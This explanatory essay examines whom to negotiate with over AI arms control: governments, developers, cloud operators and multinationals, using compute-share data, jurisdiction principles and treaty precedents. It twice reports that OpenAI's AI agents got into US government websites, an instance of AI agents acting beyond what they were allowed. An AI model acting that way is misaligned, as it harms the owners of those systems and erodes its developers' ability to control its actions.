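# Who to negotiate with on AI and international security: states, companies and multinationals

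## What makes a counterpart, and why AI has no obvious one

Arms control means limiting weapons by agreement between states. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, defines it broadly to include agreements on research, development, production, deployment or use. Treaties apply at different stages. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty aims to keep the underlying technology from spreading. The bans on land mines and cluster munitions forbid countries to make or stockpile the weapons but don't restrict the underlying technology. New START, the last treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear forces, let both sides keep such weapons but capped the number. Other rules cover only what an army may do in war.

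National law governs export controls. A government lists the goods, software and technical knowledge that companies under its jurisdiction need a licence to send abroad. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department said it would decide case by case on licences for certain advanced chips bound for China, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Governments sometimes coordinate such controls. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement with no legal force, limits exports of certain classes of missile, and Lamberth and Scharre consider it a success.

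The counterpart in a negotiation is the party whose promise would change what happens. In negotiations over nuclear missiles, the counterpart was obvious. With artificial intelligence (AI) there are several candidates, because private companies build the most capable models, use hardware from several countries, and serve customers in many more. A negotiator could approach a developer's home government, the government of the country where its data centres stand, the countries that supply its chips, or the company itself.

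### Why the missile talks had an obvious counterpart

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed several agreements on missiles and missile defences, including SALT I, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The rules were complicated, which Lamberth and Scharre generally regard as a handicap. They think these treaties were workable despite this because only two parties had to agree, and because the limits applied to building weapons in peacetime rather than using them in war.

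The two governments also commanded the forces they were limiting. American companies built missiles, but the US government was their only lawful customer and decided how many to buy and where to put them. Soviet missile factories belonged to the state. Once the leaders had agreed on a ceiling, they could order their officers to keep to it. Each side could monitor the other, relying on its own intelligence services for SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Each could also respond to a breach by building more weapons, and Lamberth and Scharre think fear of a response in kind does more to make states comply than an agreement's legal status.

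Governments never had perfect command of their forces. Britain and Germany both began the Second World War bombing only military targets. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return and the restraint collapsed, but each government could still order its bombers to stop.

The success of an arms control agreement depends more on who signs it than on how many do. In a passage that appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof observed that a ban could hardly count as successful if most of the world ratified it but the states that produce or use the weapon did not. Applied to AI, her point favors companies over governments as counterparts, because most of the producers are companies.

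The nuclear arms control system is in poor shape to take on the problem. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it, and negotiators at that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty cut all language on AI from their draft, as Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) recount in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*. The paper argues that AI fits badly with treaties that define and count objects, because its most important effects may come through the systems it changes.

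### One model, several countries

A single AI model can depend on companies in several countries. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released the language model R1 in January 2025. R1's supply chain starts in the Netherlands, where ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. In Taiwan, TSMC uses such machines to make chips designed by other companies, including Nvidia, of California. DeepSeek has said that it trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip with reduced capabilities that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules at the time.

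DeepSeek trained its R1 model in China and published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. Microsoft, an American multinational, has offered R1 to customers of its cloud service. Global Times, citing an American notice of 27 October 2026, reported that the US Department of Homeland Security has ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems.

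A different government has the most control at each step. The Netherlands can refuse a licence for the machine, Taiwan can regulate the factory, the United States can forbid the sale of the chip, and China can give orders to DeepSeek. Once a model's weights are public, it is too late to use any of those powers to control that model, and DeepSeek cannot recall the copies. A developer that keeps its weights private, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models, can still switch a model off.

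Training need not happen in the developer's own country either. Developers often rent their computing power, and three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) held 65% of the world cloud market in 2024, according to *Between retreat and return* (Bosoer, 2026). The data centre may be in yet another country. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule meant to stop companies with headquarters in China from reaching advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026). In such a case, American law applies to the chips, the host state's law applies to the data centre, and Beijing has authority over the company renting the computing power.

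The chain ends with customers of every kind. Chatham House, a London research institute, has noted that by 2025 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each signed deals with the US Department of Defense, while selling or giving much the same technology to office workers and students. AI is in this sense dual-use, with civilian and military purposes, and it is hard to limit the military product without also limiting the civilian one.

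### Authority, control and accountability

Three tests help to sort the candidates. A party has authority if its promise binds the people concerned, control if it can in practice start or stop the activity, and accountability if others can check what it does and make it answer for a breach. These tests are a working tool and do not come from any treaty. The two superpowers in the missile talks passed all three tolerably well.

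A government's main strength as a counterpart is its authority. It can pass laws, license exports and exclude suppliers from public contracts, but only for people and goods within its legal reach, and in a country with independent courts a judge may overrule it. It is also accountable in the way that is usual in arms control, because other states can monitor it and retaliate. It is weakest on control. No ministry operates the training runs at OpenAI or DeepSeek, and Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, a 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the leading laboratories understand what they are building better than regulators do. A government that promises restraint on the laboratories' behalf may therefore not know whether they are complying.

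For a single developer, the order is nearly reversed. It can halt its own training run immediately, but its control over a finished system is less certain. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its AI agents had got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the securities regulator, as Görgen (2026) recounts in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. A developer's promise also binds only that developer, so its rivals could carry on. In a passage that appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic wrote that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree.

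A developer looks weakest as a counterpart on accountability. On 29 September 2026 the heads of several large technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls over their AI systems. Görgen, a critic of the deal, points out that it names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. After a later meeting, on 3 December, the White House said that the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) would hire outside auditors by the end of the year and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These measures provide some checking, but a foreign government would have little reason to rely on an auditor the company hires or a committee of its own board. Nor could it easily retaliate in kind against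 a company; it would have to strike at the company's trade or its home state.

A multinational is a group of companies under common control with entities in several countries. Its head office can instruct subsidiaries around the world, which gives it more reach than most governments have. Microsoft, for example, can remove R1 from its cloud. But each subsidiary must also obey the law of the country it operates in, and following one government's order may be an offence under another's law. A multinational can therefore keep a promise to one state only as long as the other states allow it to.

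Companies generally lack the legal capacity to sign treaties, but legal capacity alone does not determine who can be a counterpart. Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal status has had little effect on whether arms control succeeds. Germany used poison gas in the First World War despite treaty limits, while informal and even unspoken understandings have sometimes held.

### Triangular diplomacy

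Scholars of international business faced a version of this problem a generation ago. *Rival States, Rival Firms* (Strange, Stopford and Henley, 1991) studied how multinationals dealt with the governments of Brazil, Malaysia and Kenya. It concluded that diplomacy had become triangular: states still bargained with each other, but they also bargained with firms, and firms bargained with one another. It added that multinationals were getting harder to tie to any one nation, which matters to anyone hoping that a home state can speak for its companies. In *States, Firms and Diplomacy* (1992), Strange urged her own discipline to study firms as actors in world politics.

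AI diplomacy now involves bargaining between states, between states and firms, and among firms. The United States and nine partner governments signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains in San Francisco on 15 November 2026, and Washington and Beijing have opened separate talks. The White House accord is a bargain between a state and firms. A pause of the kind Anthropic describes would depend, at least partly, on bargaining among firms.

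The idea needs care when applied to AI, because it came from a time when governments and firms were on friendlier terms. Stopford (2005), in *Revisiting Rival States*, recalled that in the late 1980s governments were competing for wealth more than for territory, and were offering multinationals generous incentives to invest. In an agreement on dangerous AI, governments would instead be asking firms to hold back, and a government that is also trying to attract a data centre may not press them hard. Stopford also mentions that the United Nations worked for years on a code of conduct for multinationals and never completed it.

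### Sovereigns or subjects

Strange and her colleagues treated firms as parties to a bargain. In 2021 the political analyst Ian Bremmer went further, arguing that the world was becoming "technopolar", shaped by a few technology companies as well as by states. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he summarised his case that these companies exercise a kind of sovereignty over digital space because they built it and set its rules. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, while Congress and the courts, in Bremmer's telling, were powerless to respond. He also notes that Microsoft, not the National Security Agency, first discovered Russian hackers inside American government systems. Older companies such as the East India Company also influenced world politics, but they worked in physical space and through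 governments.

Bremmer sorted the companies by outlook. Globalists want states to leave them alone, nationalists ultimately serve their home state, and techno-utopians hope to supplant states altogether. A home government could plausibly speak for a nationalist company, but much less plausibly for a globalist one. Whatever their outlook, the companies answer to shareholders, employees, users and advertisers, according to Bremmer, whom The Week quotes in *Is Big Tech its own country?*. His list does not include foreign governments.

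Bremmer revised the argument in 2025. His best evidence for corporate power was the war in Ukraine, where Elon Musk's company SpaceX kept the country online with its Starlink satellites and Musk later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian naval attack. According to Bremmer's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, even the Pentagon could not change Musk's mind. But states had also asserted their power, by banning exports of advanced chips and, in China, by tightly controlling the technology sector. Companies close to Washington, such as Microsoft and Palantir, prospered, while Apple and Tesla, which had depended on open markets, suffered. Bremmer now describes a hybrid order, in which technology firms and the state are becoming intertwined in the United States and firms serve the Communist Party in China. If he is right, a foreign negotiator in Washington may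 find it hard to tell whether the officials and executives they meet are speaking for the government or for the companies.

Segal applies a similar view to AI. He calls the leading laboratories both indispensable partners for states and "powerful geopolitical actors in their own right", and he warns that they could set technical standards before governments do, or cut weaker states off from their models in a dispute. His main evidence is that American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The gap is real, but this comparison exaggerates it because the federal figure leaves out defence and private investment covers much besides research.

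The opposing view is that firms remain subjects of the states that license them. Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, argued this in a 2021 column, excerpted at length in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021). He argued that corporations exist because governments grant them legal personality and limited liability, that the Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not get the chips it needed because a government blocked the sales, and that states keep the legitimate use of force. Bremmer had conceded from the start that servers, data centres, money and staff all sit on some state's territory, under its laws. Bosoer takes a position in between. Denmark has appointed an ambassador to the technology industry and the European Union has opened an office in Silicon Valley, which suggests that governments treat these firms as more than ordinary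 businesses, but she sees no clear sign that the state is retreating.

Both camps can cite the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in their favour. Anthropic insisted on contractual limits to what the US government could do with its models, and in March 2026 the government declared the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. In August a federal court in California threw out one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court reasoned that the Pentagon needed only a reasonable concern that the model might refuse to cooperate during an operation,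 and did not have to show hostile intent by its developer.

That is a broad power to shut a company out, and it supports Walt's side of the argument. On the other side, Segal notes that the Pentagon made the designation while Anthropic's model was supporting American military operations in Iran, so the state was punishing a supplier it was still using. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks the central issue was always who controls security capabilities that private companies develop and run, rather than the ethics of military AI. Anthropic is contesting the September ruling. Even if the ruling stands, it only restricts whose products the department and its contractors may use, and Anthropic can still train its next model.

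## Finding out who controls the technology

The three tests help a negotiator judge one candidate at a time, but not draw up the full list of parties an agreement needs. For that, the negotiator should first settle what the agreement is to restrain, then find out who could stop that activity, and only then ask which governments have legal power over those people. A negotiator who began with the great powers might well forget Taiwan, despite its obvious ability to halt the supply of chips.

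### Four things an agreement could restrain

An agreement could limit the supply of chips, the training of new models, the spread of model weights, or how armed forces use finished systems. Each of these limits would have to be negotiated with different parties.

Only a few companies could stop the supply of chips. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute (the computing power that trains and runs models), according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). ASML makes the machines used to make the chips. A negotiator would therefore need to deal with these three companies and with the governments in Taipei, Washington and The Hague. China belongs on the list too, because Huawei makes its own AI chips. Its output is still small. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, puts it at less than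 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, measured in compute. The main weakness of this approach is that it only affects new chips, because those already in data centres will keep running whatever the suppliers promise.

The developer, the operator (the company that runs the data centre) and the host state could each stop a training run. The state could order the site to close or cut off its electricity. Operators matter because many developers rent their compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. In these cases, a promise from the cloud company would be a useful backstop if the developer broke its own. Google and Meta probably train mostly on their own chips. Their developers and operators answer to the same board, so a negotiator gets one promise instead of two.

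The spread of weights depends on the developer until it publishes them, and on any cloud company that hosts the model on its behalf.

Military use is closest to the older pattern of arms control. Armed forces choose what to deploy, so the government is the natural party to negotiate with. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a developer can object to a particular use, but a defence ministry can buy from a rival or download an open-weight model. A limit on military use would also need the agreement of states that have armies but little or no AI industry.

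### Territory and nationality

Once the negotiator knows who could stop the activity, the next step is to find the governments with jurisdiction over them. International law recognises several grounds for jurisdiction, and two matter most here. The territorial principle allows a state to regulate conduct that happens on its territory or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle allows it to regulate its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. A data centre that Microsoft runs in Malaysia therefore comes under Malaysian law because of its location and American law because Microsoft is an American company, and the two governments may give Microsoft conflicting orders.

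The two principles can produce different lists. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data-centre capacity, and records which countries take part in each. It separates the elements a country's companies supply from those produced on its territory. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one of them involves production or operations in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one element, but four are located in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing. A negotiator would approach Switzerland about what its companies do abroad and Vietnam about what foreign companies do in its factories. The counts don't show how important each element is, so supplying nine elements need not give a country more influence than hosting four.

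Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link establishes government control. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about data centres in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. They call a company's nationality a "jurisdictional hook", a legal basis for a government to claim power over something otherwise out of its reach. Whether the claim has any effect depends on the government's means of enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. These laws are some evidence that such claims can work, but handing over data is a much smaller demand than shutting down a foreign customer's training run. Richardson and colleagues expect that Washington would have to negotiate such claims with the host countries, as it did over access to data.

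### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues tried to estimate how much computing capacity abroad a government could reach through its own companies. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute" projects, such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They then checked the underlying news reports, government announcements and industry sources by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had listed 775 projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with about $360 billion of existing and planned investment.

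The study recorded which company operated each project and where that company was headquartered. Most projects do not disclose how many chips they contain, so the study uses investment value as a stand-in for compute. A project that costs twice as much counts as having twice the compute.

American companies tend to run the large sites. They operated 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of the value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the shares were 27% and 56%. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects, accounting for 5% of the value, most of it inside China. In 26 countries, American companies accounted for all the value that the researchers could link to an American or Chinese operator. Chinese companies did so in eight countries, mainly in Africa and South Asia. Some large projects in India, Taiwan, South Korea, South Africa and elsewhere had no identifiable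 American or Chinese operator. For those sites, a negotiator would have to deal with the host government or a local company.

The study then estimates how much of the world's compute the United States could claim jurisdiction over. It takes from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, a figure of 54% for the share of capacity on American soil, which comes under American law by territory. That leaves 46% abroad. If American companies operate 48% of that remainder, the total is

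54 + (0.48 × 46) = 76%.

With the 56% figure for AI projects, the total rises to 80%.

This sum is best treated as an illustration, because the 54% refers to capacity and the 48% to money. Synergy's figure also comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of the biggest internet companies, and only some of their capacity is for AI.

A bigger problem is that the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which account for 36% of the value. The calculation in effect counts none of these as American-run. If American companies run the same share of these by value as they do of the identified projects, about 75%, the total would be close to 89%. If they run all of them, it would be 93%. There is also an error in the other direction, because China publishes little about its data centres. With more Chinese sites in the sample, the American share of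 foreign capacity would fall, and Richardson and colleagues accept that 76% may be too high for this reason.

The search question may also have skewed the sample, since a question about "sovereign compute" is likely to find projects that governments have publicised and miss ordinary commercial ones. Still, the broad finding seems fairly safe. Many governments have encouraged local data centres to gain control over their own computing, and foreign companies run a large share of what was built.

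### The count with newer figures

Epoch AI announced better data on AI chips in October 2026, using customs records and estimates of domestic production to work out where the world's AI compute had gone. Since 2022, 72% had gone to the United States, about 10% to China (including chips that China makes itself), and about 18% to everyone else. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, gives Epoch's figures by year. The American share of new compute was between 60% and 63% from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025, and 78% in the first half of 2026.

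Other counts measure slightly different things, which is worth keeping in mind when an official or an executive quotes one of them.

| What the figure counts | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale data-centre capacity, 2025 | 54% | not given | Synergy, cited by Richardson and colleagues |
| Performance of AI clusters by location, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute supplied from 2022 to mid-2026, by destination | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
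| AI compute supplied in the first half of 2026, by destination | 78% | not given | Banyan Hill |
| AI compute that five American companies own, end of 2025 | 71% | not applicable | Epoch AI |

Using the 72% in the earlier sum and leaving out China's ten points gives 72 + (0.48 × 18), or about 81%. Replacing the 48% with the share for AI projects, 56%, raises this only to 82%. Including China would give about 85%, but that assumes American companies run almost half the AI compute there, which is implausible. So American jurisdiction probably applies to about four-fifths of the world's AI compute, now mostly through territory. Nationality adds nine or ten points, compared with 22 in the original sum. The second digit of these totals is unreliable because the figure for foreign operators still dates from 2024 and is based on investment values.

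Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds around 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. The five companies' share is close to the share located in the United States only by coincidence, since some of their chips are abroad and other companies, such as SpaceX and CoreWeave, own chips in the United States.

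For an agreement on training, the most important question may be who is using the chips, and neither location nor ownership shows that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) launched a separate set of estimates of chip use, but it covers only five of the largest developers. Counting by user changes China's position most. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that about 24% of China's compute would come from remote access to data centres abroad by the end of 2026, three-quarters of them in South-East Asia. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, an interview with two former White House officials, puts the figure at two-fifths. The estimates differ so much partly because cloud companies seldom reveal who their customers are.

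Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Customs records probably attribute many of these chips to the country that last declared them. The Federal Reserve (2026), using earlier Epoch data, also warns that figures for Chinese computing are lower bounds. A negotiator who relied on the 10% figure would underestimate how much computing power Chinese developers can use.

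The Commerce Department's November rule on data centres in third countries will limit how much computing power those centres can rent to Chinese companies without an American licence. Chris McGuire, one of the former officials in the ChinaTalk interview, put the limit at roughly 200 of Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips, or about 800 H100s. He thinks this would seriously restrict the training of leading models, which takes at least thousands of chips. According to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*, the rule takes effect 90 days after its official publication, and analysts expect Malaysia to lose the most investment.

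The rule does not apply inside the United States, which McGuire considers a serious loophole. He expects Chinese companies to move their renting from Malaysia to northern Virginia unless the department closes it. That move would help anyone deciding whom to negotiate with, because Washington would gain territorial jurisdiction over Chinese training runs for which it now depends on Malaysia's cooperation.

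### How many parties are enough

Few agreements need everyone. Suppose the negotiator knows what share of the activity each party controls. Write *s*ᵢ for the share of party *i*, and *T* for the share that the agreement must cover to be worth having. The necessary counterparts are then:

- the smallest set *S* of parties whose shares add up to at least the threshold, so that Σ*s*ᵢ ≥ *T* for the parties in *S*; and
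- every other party that could defeat the agreement on its own.

To find *S*, one ranks the parties by share and adds up the shares, largest first, until the total reaches *T*. This works only if the shares do not overlap. If one counts by both territory and nationality, an American data centre in Malaysia appears under both countries, but it must be counted only once in the total.

A party can block an agreement if its share is greater than 1 − *T*, because the others cannot reach the threshold without it. A party with a smaller share may also be able to block one. Taiwan has little of the world's AI compute, but an agreement to limit the supply of chips would collapse if TSMC kept selling to any buyer. A party may also be able to do alone what an agreement forbids, on a scale large enough to matter.

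Epoch AI's shares by location show why both parts of the rule are necessary. At a threshold of two-thirds, the United States is sufficient by itself, so the agreement would have only one member. At 80%, the smallest sufficient set is the United States and China, which together hold 82%. At 90%, they would need partners holding another eight points. China's share is large enough to block an agreement only if the threshold is above 90%. But an American government is unlikely to hold its own companies back while China's carry on, and China has the means to do so. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, an article on a Russian technology site about the same Institute for Progress research, puts China's total compute at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, counting domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. China belongs on the list because of what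 it could do with that compute, whatever its share.

The choice of *T* should depend on how much harm the parties outside the agreement could do. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres have about 1.7 million, a tenth of the total. An agreement covering 90% of the world's compute would therefore leave enough outside it for another company the size of OpenAI, and one covering two-thirds would leave enough for three. This comparison is crude because the two figures may not refer to the same date, OpenAI uses much of its capacity to serve customers, and chips in many countries cannot easily train one model together. But it suggests that a high threshold may be less strict than it sounds.

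Epoch also finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. An agreement signed only by those developers would leave out most of the world's AI compute, and a newcomer could rent some of it. This is a fairly strong argument for including the cloud companies.

Two older treaties show what happens when negotiators write such rules into law. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It was to take effect once it had been ratified by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of the chemicals in 1986. It took effect on 1 January 1989. A threshold based on share of consumption suited the problem because damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount released. A small country that stayed out did little harm. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries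 outside it, which gave them a reason to join.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes the opposite approach. It lists 44 states that had nuclear power or research reactors and had taken part in the negotiations, and all of them must ratify before it can enter into force. This requirement makes sense because a single state can develop a bomb, and restraint by the others does not reduce the effect of its test. But it also gives each of the 44 a veto. The United States and China signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea did not sign. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing. The treaty has never entered into force, although the monitoring stations set up for it are operating.

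AI has something of both problems. The overall pace of development depends partly on how much compute the industry uses, and a threshold by share would suit a limit on that use. A single dangerous training run is more like a nuclear test. An agreement to prevent one needs every party able to carry it out, so the negotiator has to list those parties by name.

Not every named party needs a veto over the start of the agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states. It entered into force in 1970 without France or China, which both had nuclear weapons and joined only in 1992. An AI agreement could also begin with a few indispensable parties and let them withdraw if a named outsider went ahead. The risk is that the outsider never joins and the early members lose patience.

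A base year would also work less well for AI than it did for ozone-depleting chemicals. The Montreal negotiators could use consumption in 1986 because the market was mature. The American share of new AI compute rose by at least 15 percentage points between 2024 and the first half of 2026, so a treaty that fixed each country's share at its 2024 level would already be out of date. The parties would have to agree on a way to revise the shares, and each would have an interest in the result.

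### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest case for this method because the list of people who can stop the activity changes on the day of release. Before release, the developer can decide not to publish, its home state can forbid publication, and a cloud company could refuse to rent the developer chips for training. Once a model is released, as DeepSeek's R1 was, the developer cannot recall the copies. Negotiating with a developer of open-weight models is therefore useful only before release, and any promise worth having from it must concern what it tests and withholds before then.

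Hardware owners still have some control. The largest models need expensive equipment to run at scale, so an agreement with cloud companies could make misuse harder, though a customer could still use a provider outside the agreement or run the model privately. Such agreements help less with smaller models, and if a model can run on an ordinary computer, there is nobody left to negotiate with. The same applies if someone steals and publishes the weights of a closed model.

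A threshold based on share makes little sense here. If five developers can build a model with a dangerous capability and four agree to withhold it, the fifth can still give it to everyone. Any one of them can therefore defeat the agreement, however little compute it has.

The time that a promise by the closed developers would gain depends on how far behind the open ones are. ServerNews puts the leading Chinese models about 6.5 months behind the American ones, although it also reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much compute for training. The gap between the two countries is a rough guide to the gap between open and closed models, because several leading Chinese developers publish their weights while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. The lag for open models could be longer if Chinese developers do not publish their best models.

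On that figure, if developers of closed models stopped at today's level and developers of open-weight models did not, anyone might be able to download a comparable model in about half a year. The agreement would then have to include open-weight developers near the frontier from the start, along with their home states if the developers would not agree on their own.

This may overstate the problem. The Institute for Progress credits distillation for much of China's success in keeping up. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, sometimes a competitor's. The Chinese government rejects American accusations that Chinese developers do this aggressively and maliciously. If followers depend on the leaders' outputs, a pause by the leaders would slow the followers too, and closed developers could slow them further by restricting access to their models. It is hard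 to say how much, because a follower with enough compute could continue on its own, and nobody outside the follower companies knows how much of their progress comes from distillation.

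## States that answer for their companies

Once negotiators know which governments have power over a developer, they will usually try to restrain it through one of them. States sign a treaty, then ratify it to formally consent to its terms. Each state passes an implementing law, which turns its promise to other states into a duty on companies at home. A ministry writes the detailed rules, and the government reports to the other parties on what its companies are doing.

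*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites two American laws as precedents for AI. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in 1998, after the United States joined the worldwide ban on chemical weapons. It also amended the Clean Air Act after the country ratified the Montreal Protocol.

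A treaty between states can take years to reach their companies. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, Congress passed the law implementing it eighteen months later, and international inspectors did not start visiting ordinary American chemical plants until 2000. If an AI treaty took that long to reach companies, the delay would be several times as long as the roughly six months by which the leading Chinese models trail the American ones.

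### Why a company's signature does not make a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title. An "accord" between two governments can therefore be a treaty if they mean it to bind them. Once a treaty is in force, a state cannot use its own law to justify breaking it. If an American court struck down the statute that restrained a developer, the United States would still be bound by its promises to the other parties.

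This definition applies only for the convention's purposes. Agreements between states and "other subjects of international law" may also have legal force, but that phrase mainly covers international organisations. Companies have occasionally gained limited standing in international law. In 1977 an arbitrator in a dispute between Texaco and Libya held that international law could govern an oil concession and give the company some rights, though he did not treat the concession as a treaty.

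The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co* (1952) is the standard authority on such contracts. Iran cancelled a British company's oil concession in 1932, and Britain complained to the Council of the League of Nations. With the League's mediation, the company and Iran agreed on a new concession in 1933. Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, and Britain took the dispute to the Court. Iran had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for disputes about treaties it had made since 1932, so Britain argued that the 1933 concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty with Britain.

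The International Court of Justice found, by nine votes to five, that it had no jurisdiction. It held that the agreement between Iran and the company was only a contract. Britain was not a party to it, so Iran could not claim from Britain anything the company owed. The only promise Iran had made to Britain was to negotiate with the company, and Iran had kept that promise.

The same reasoning would apply if France signed a contract with OpenAI that limited which models the company could release. France might be able to enforce the contract in court or by arbitration, but it could not demand that the United States make OpenAI comply. This would be true even if a United Nations mediator brokered the deal, since the League's involvement did not turn Iran's contract into a treaty.

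### When a state answers for a private act

A state can be responsible for what a company does even without a treaty about that company, but this is hard to establish. International law normally holds a state responsible for its own organs, such as ministries and armed forces. A state is not responsible for a company's conduct just because the company is registered there. According to the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, private conduct counts as an act of the state if those involved act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

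Nicaragua's case against the United States turned largely on how much control makes a state responsible for a private group's conduct. In 1986 the Court found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels but had not controlled the particular operations in which they allegedly committed abuses, so it was responsible for its own support but not for the abuses. A state can also become responsible for private conduct by adopting it, as Iran did after students occupied the American embassy in Tehran in 1979.

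Under this test, if the Pentagon instructed a developer to break into a foreign network, the intrusion would be an American act. If a developer's AI agents got into a foreign ministry's website on their own, as OpenAI's agents did with American government websites, the intrusion would not be an American act, even if the US government were one of the developer's largest customers.

The foreign ministry could instead argue that Washington had failed to supervise the company. A speaker in a Commission debate published by the United Nations explained that a private person's act is not the state's, but the state may be responsible if its officials ought to have prevented or punished it. The Court applied this idea to companies in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. In a passage that appears in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), it said that a state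 may be responsible if it fails to exercise due diligence, for example by not passing laws to limit emissions from private actors under its jurisdiction. The opinion creates no direct obligations for businesses, according to Chatham House's *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025).

Due diligence requires only reasonable effort. A government that licensed and inspected a developer might meet the standard even if the developer deceived it. The climate opinion also relies on environmental treaties and on a long-standing rule against damaging other countries' environment. For AI, the foreign ministry would first have to show that a comparable duty exists, and then convince a court of what counts as reasonable supervision of a developer. Its case today would probably be weak unless American officials had ignored a clear warning.

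A treaty can remove much of this uncertainty. Article VI of the *Outer Space Treaty* of 1967 makes states responsible for their national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. It also requires the "appropriate" state to authorise private activities and supervise them continuously. States are also liable for damage their space objects cause, according to UNOOSA, the United Nations office for space affairs. Article VI was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep companies out of space, and the United States, which wanted to let them in.

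China relied on the article in December 2021, when it complained to the United Nations that SpaceX satellites had twice come dangerously close to its space station. It reminded the other parties that states answer for their companies in space. The United States denied any significant danger, but it had to reply as the responsible government.

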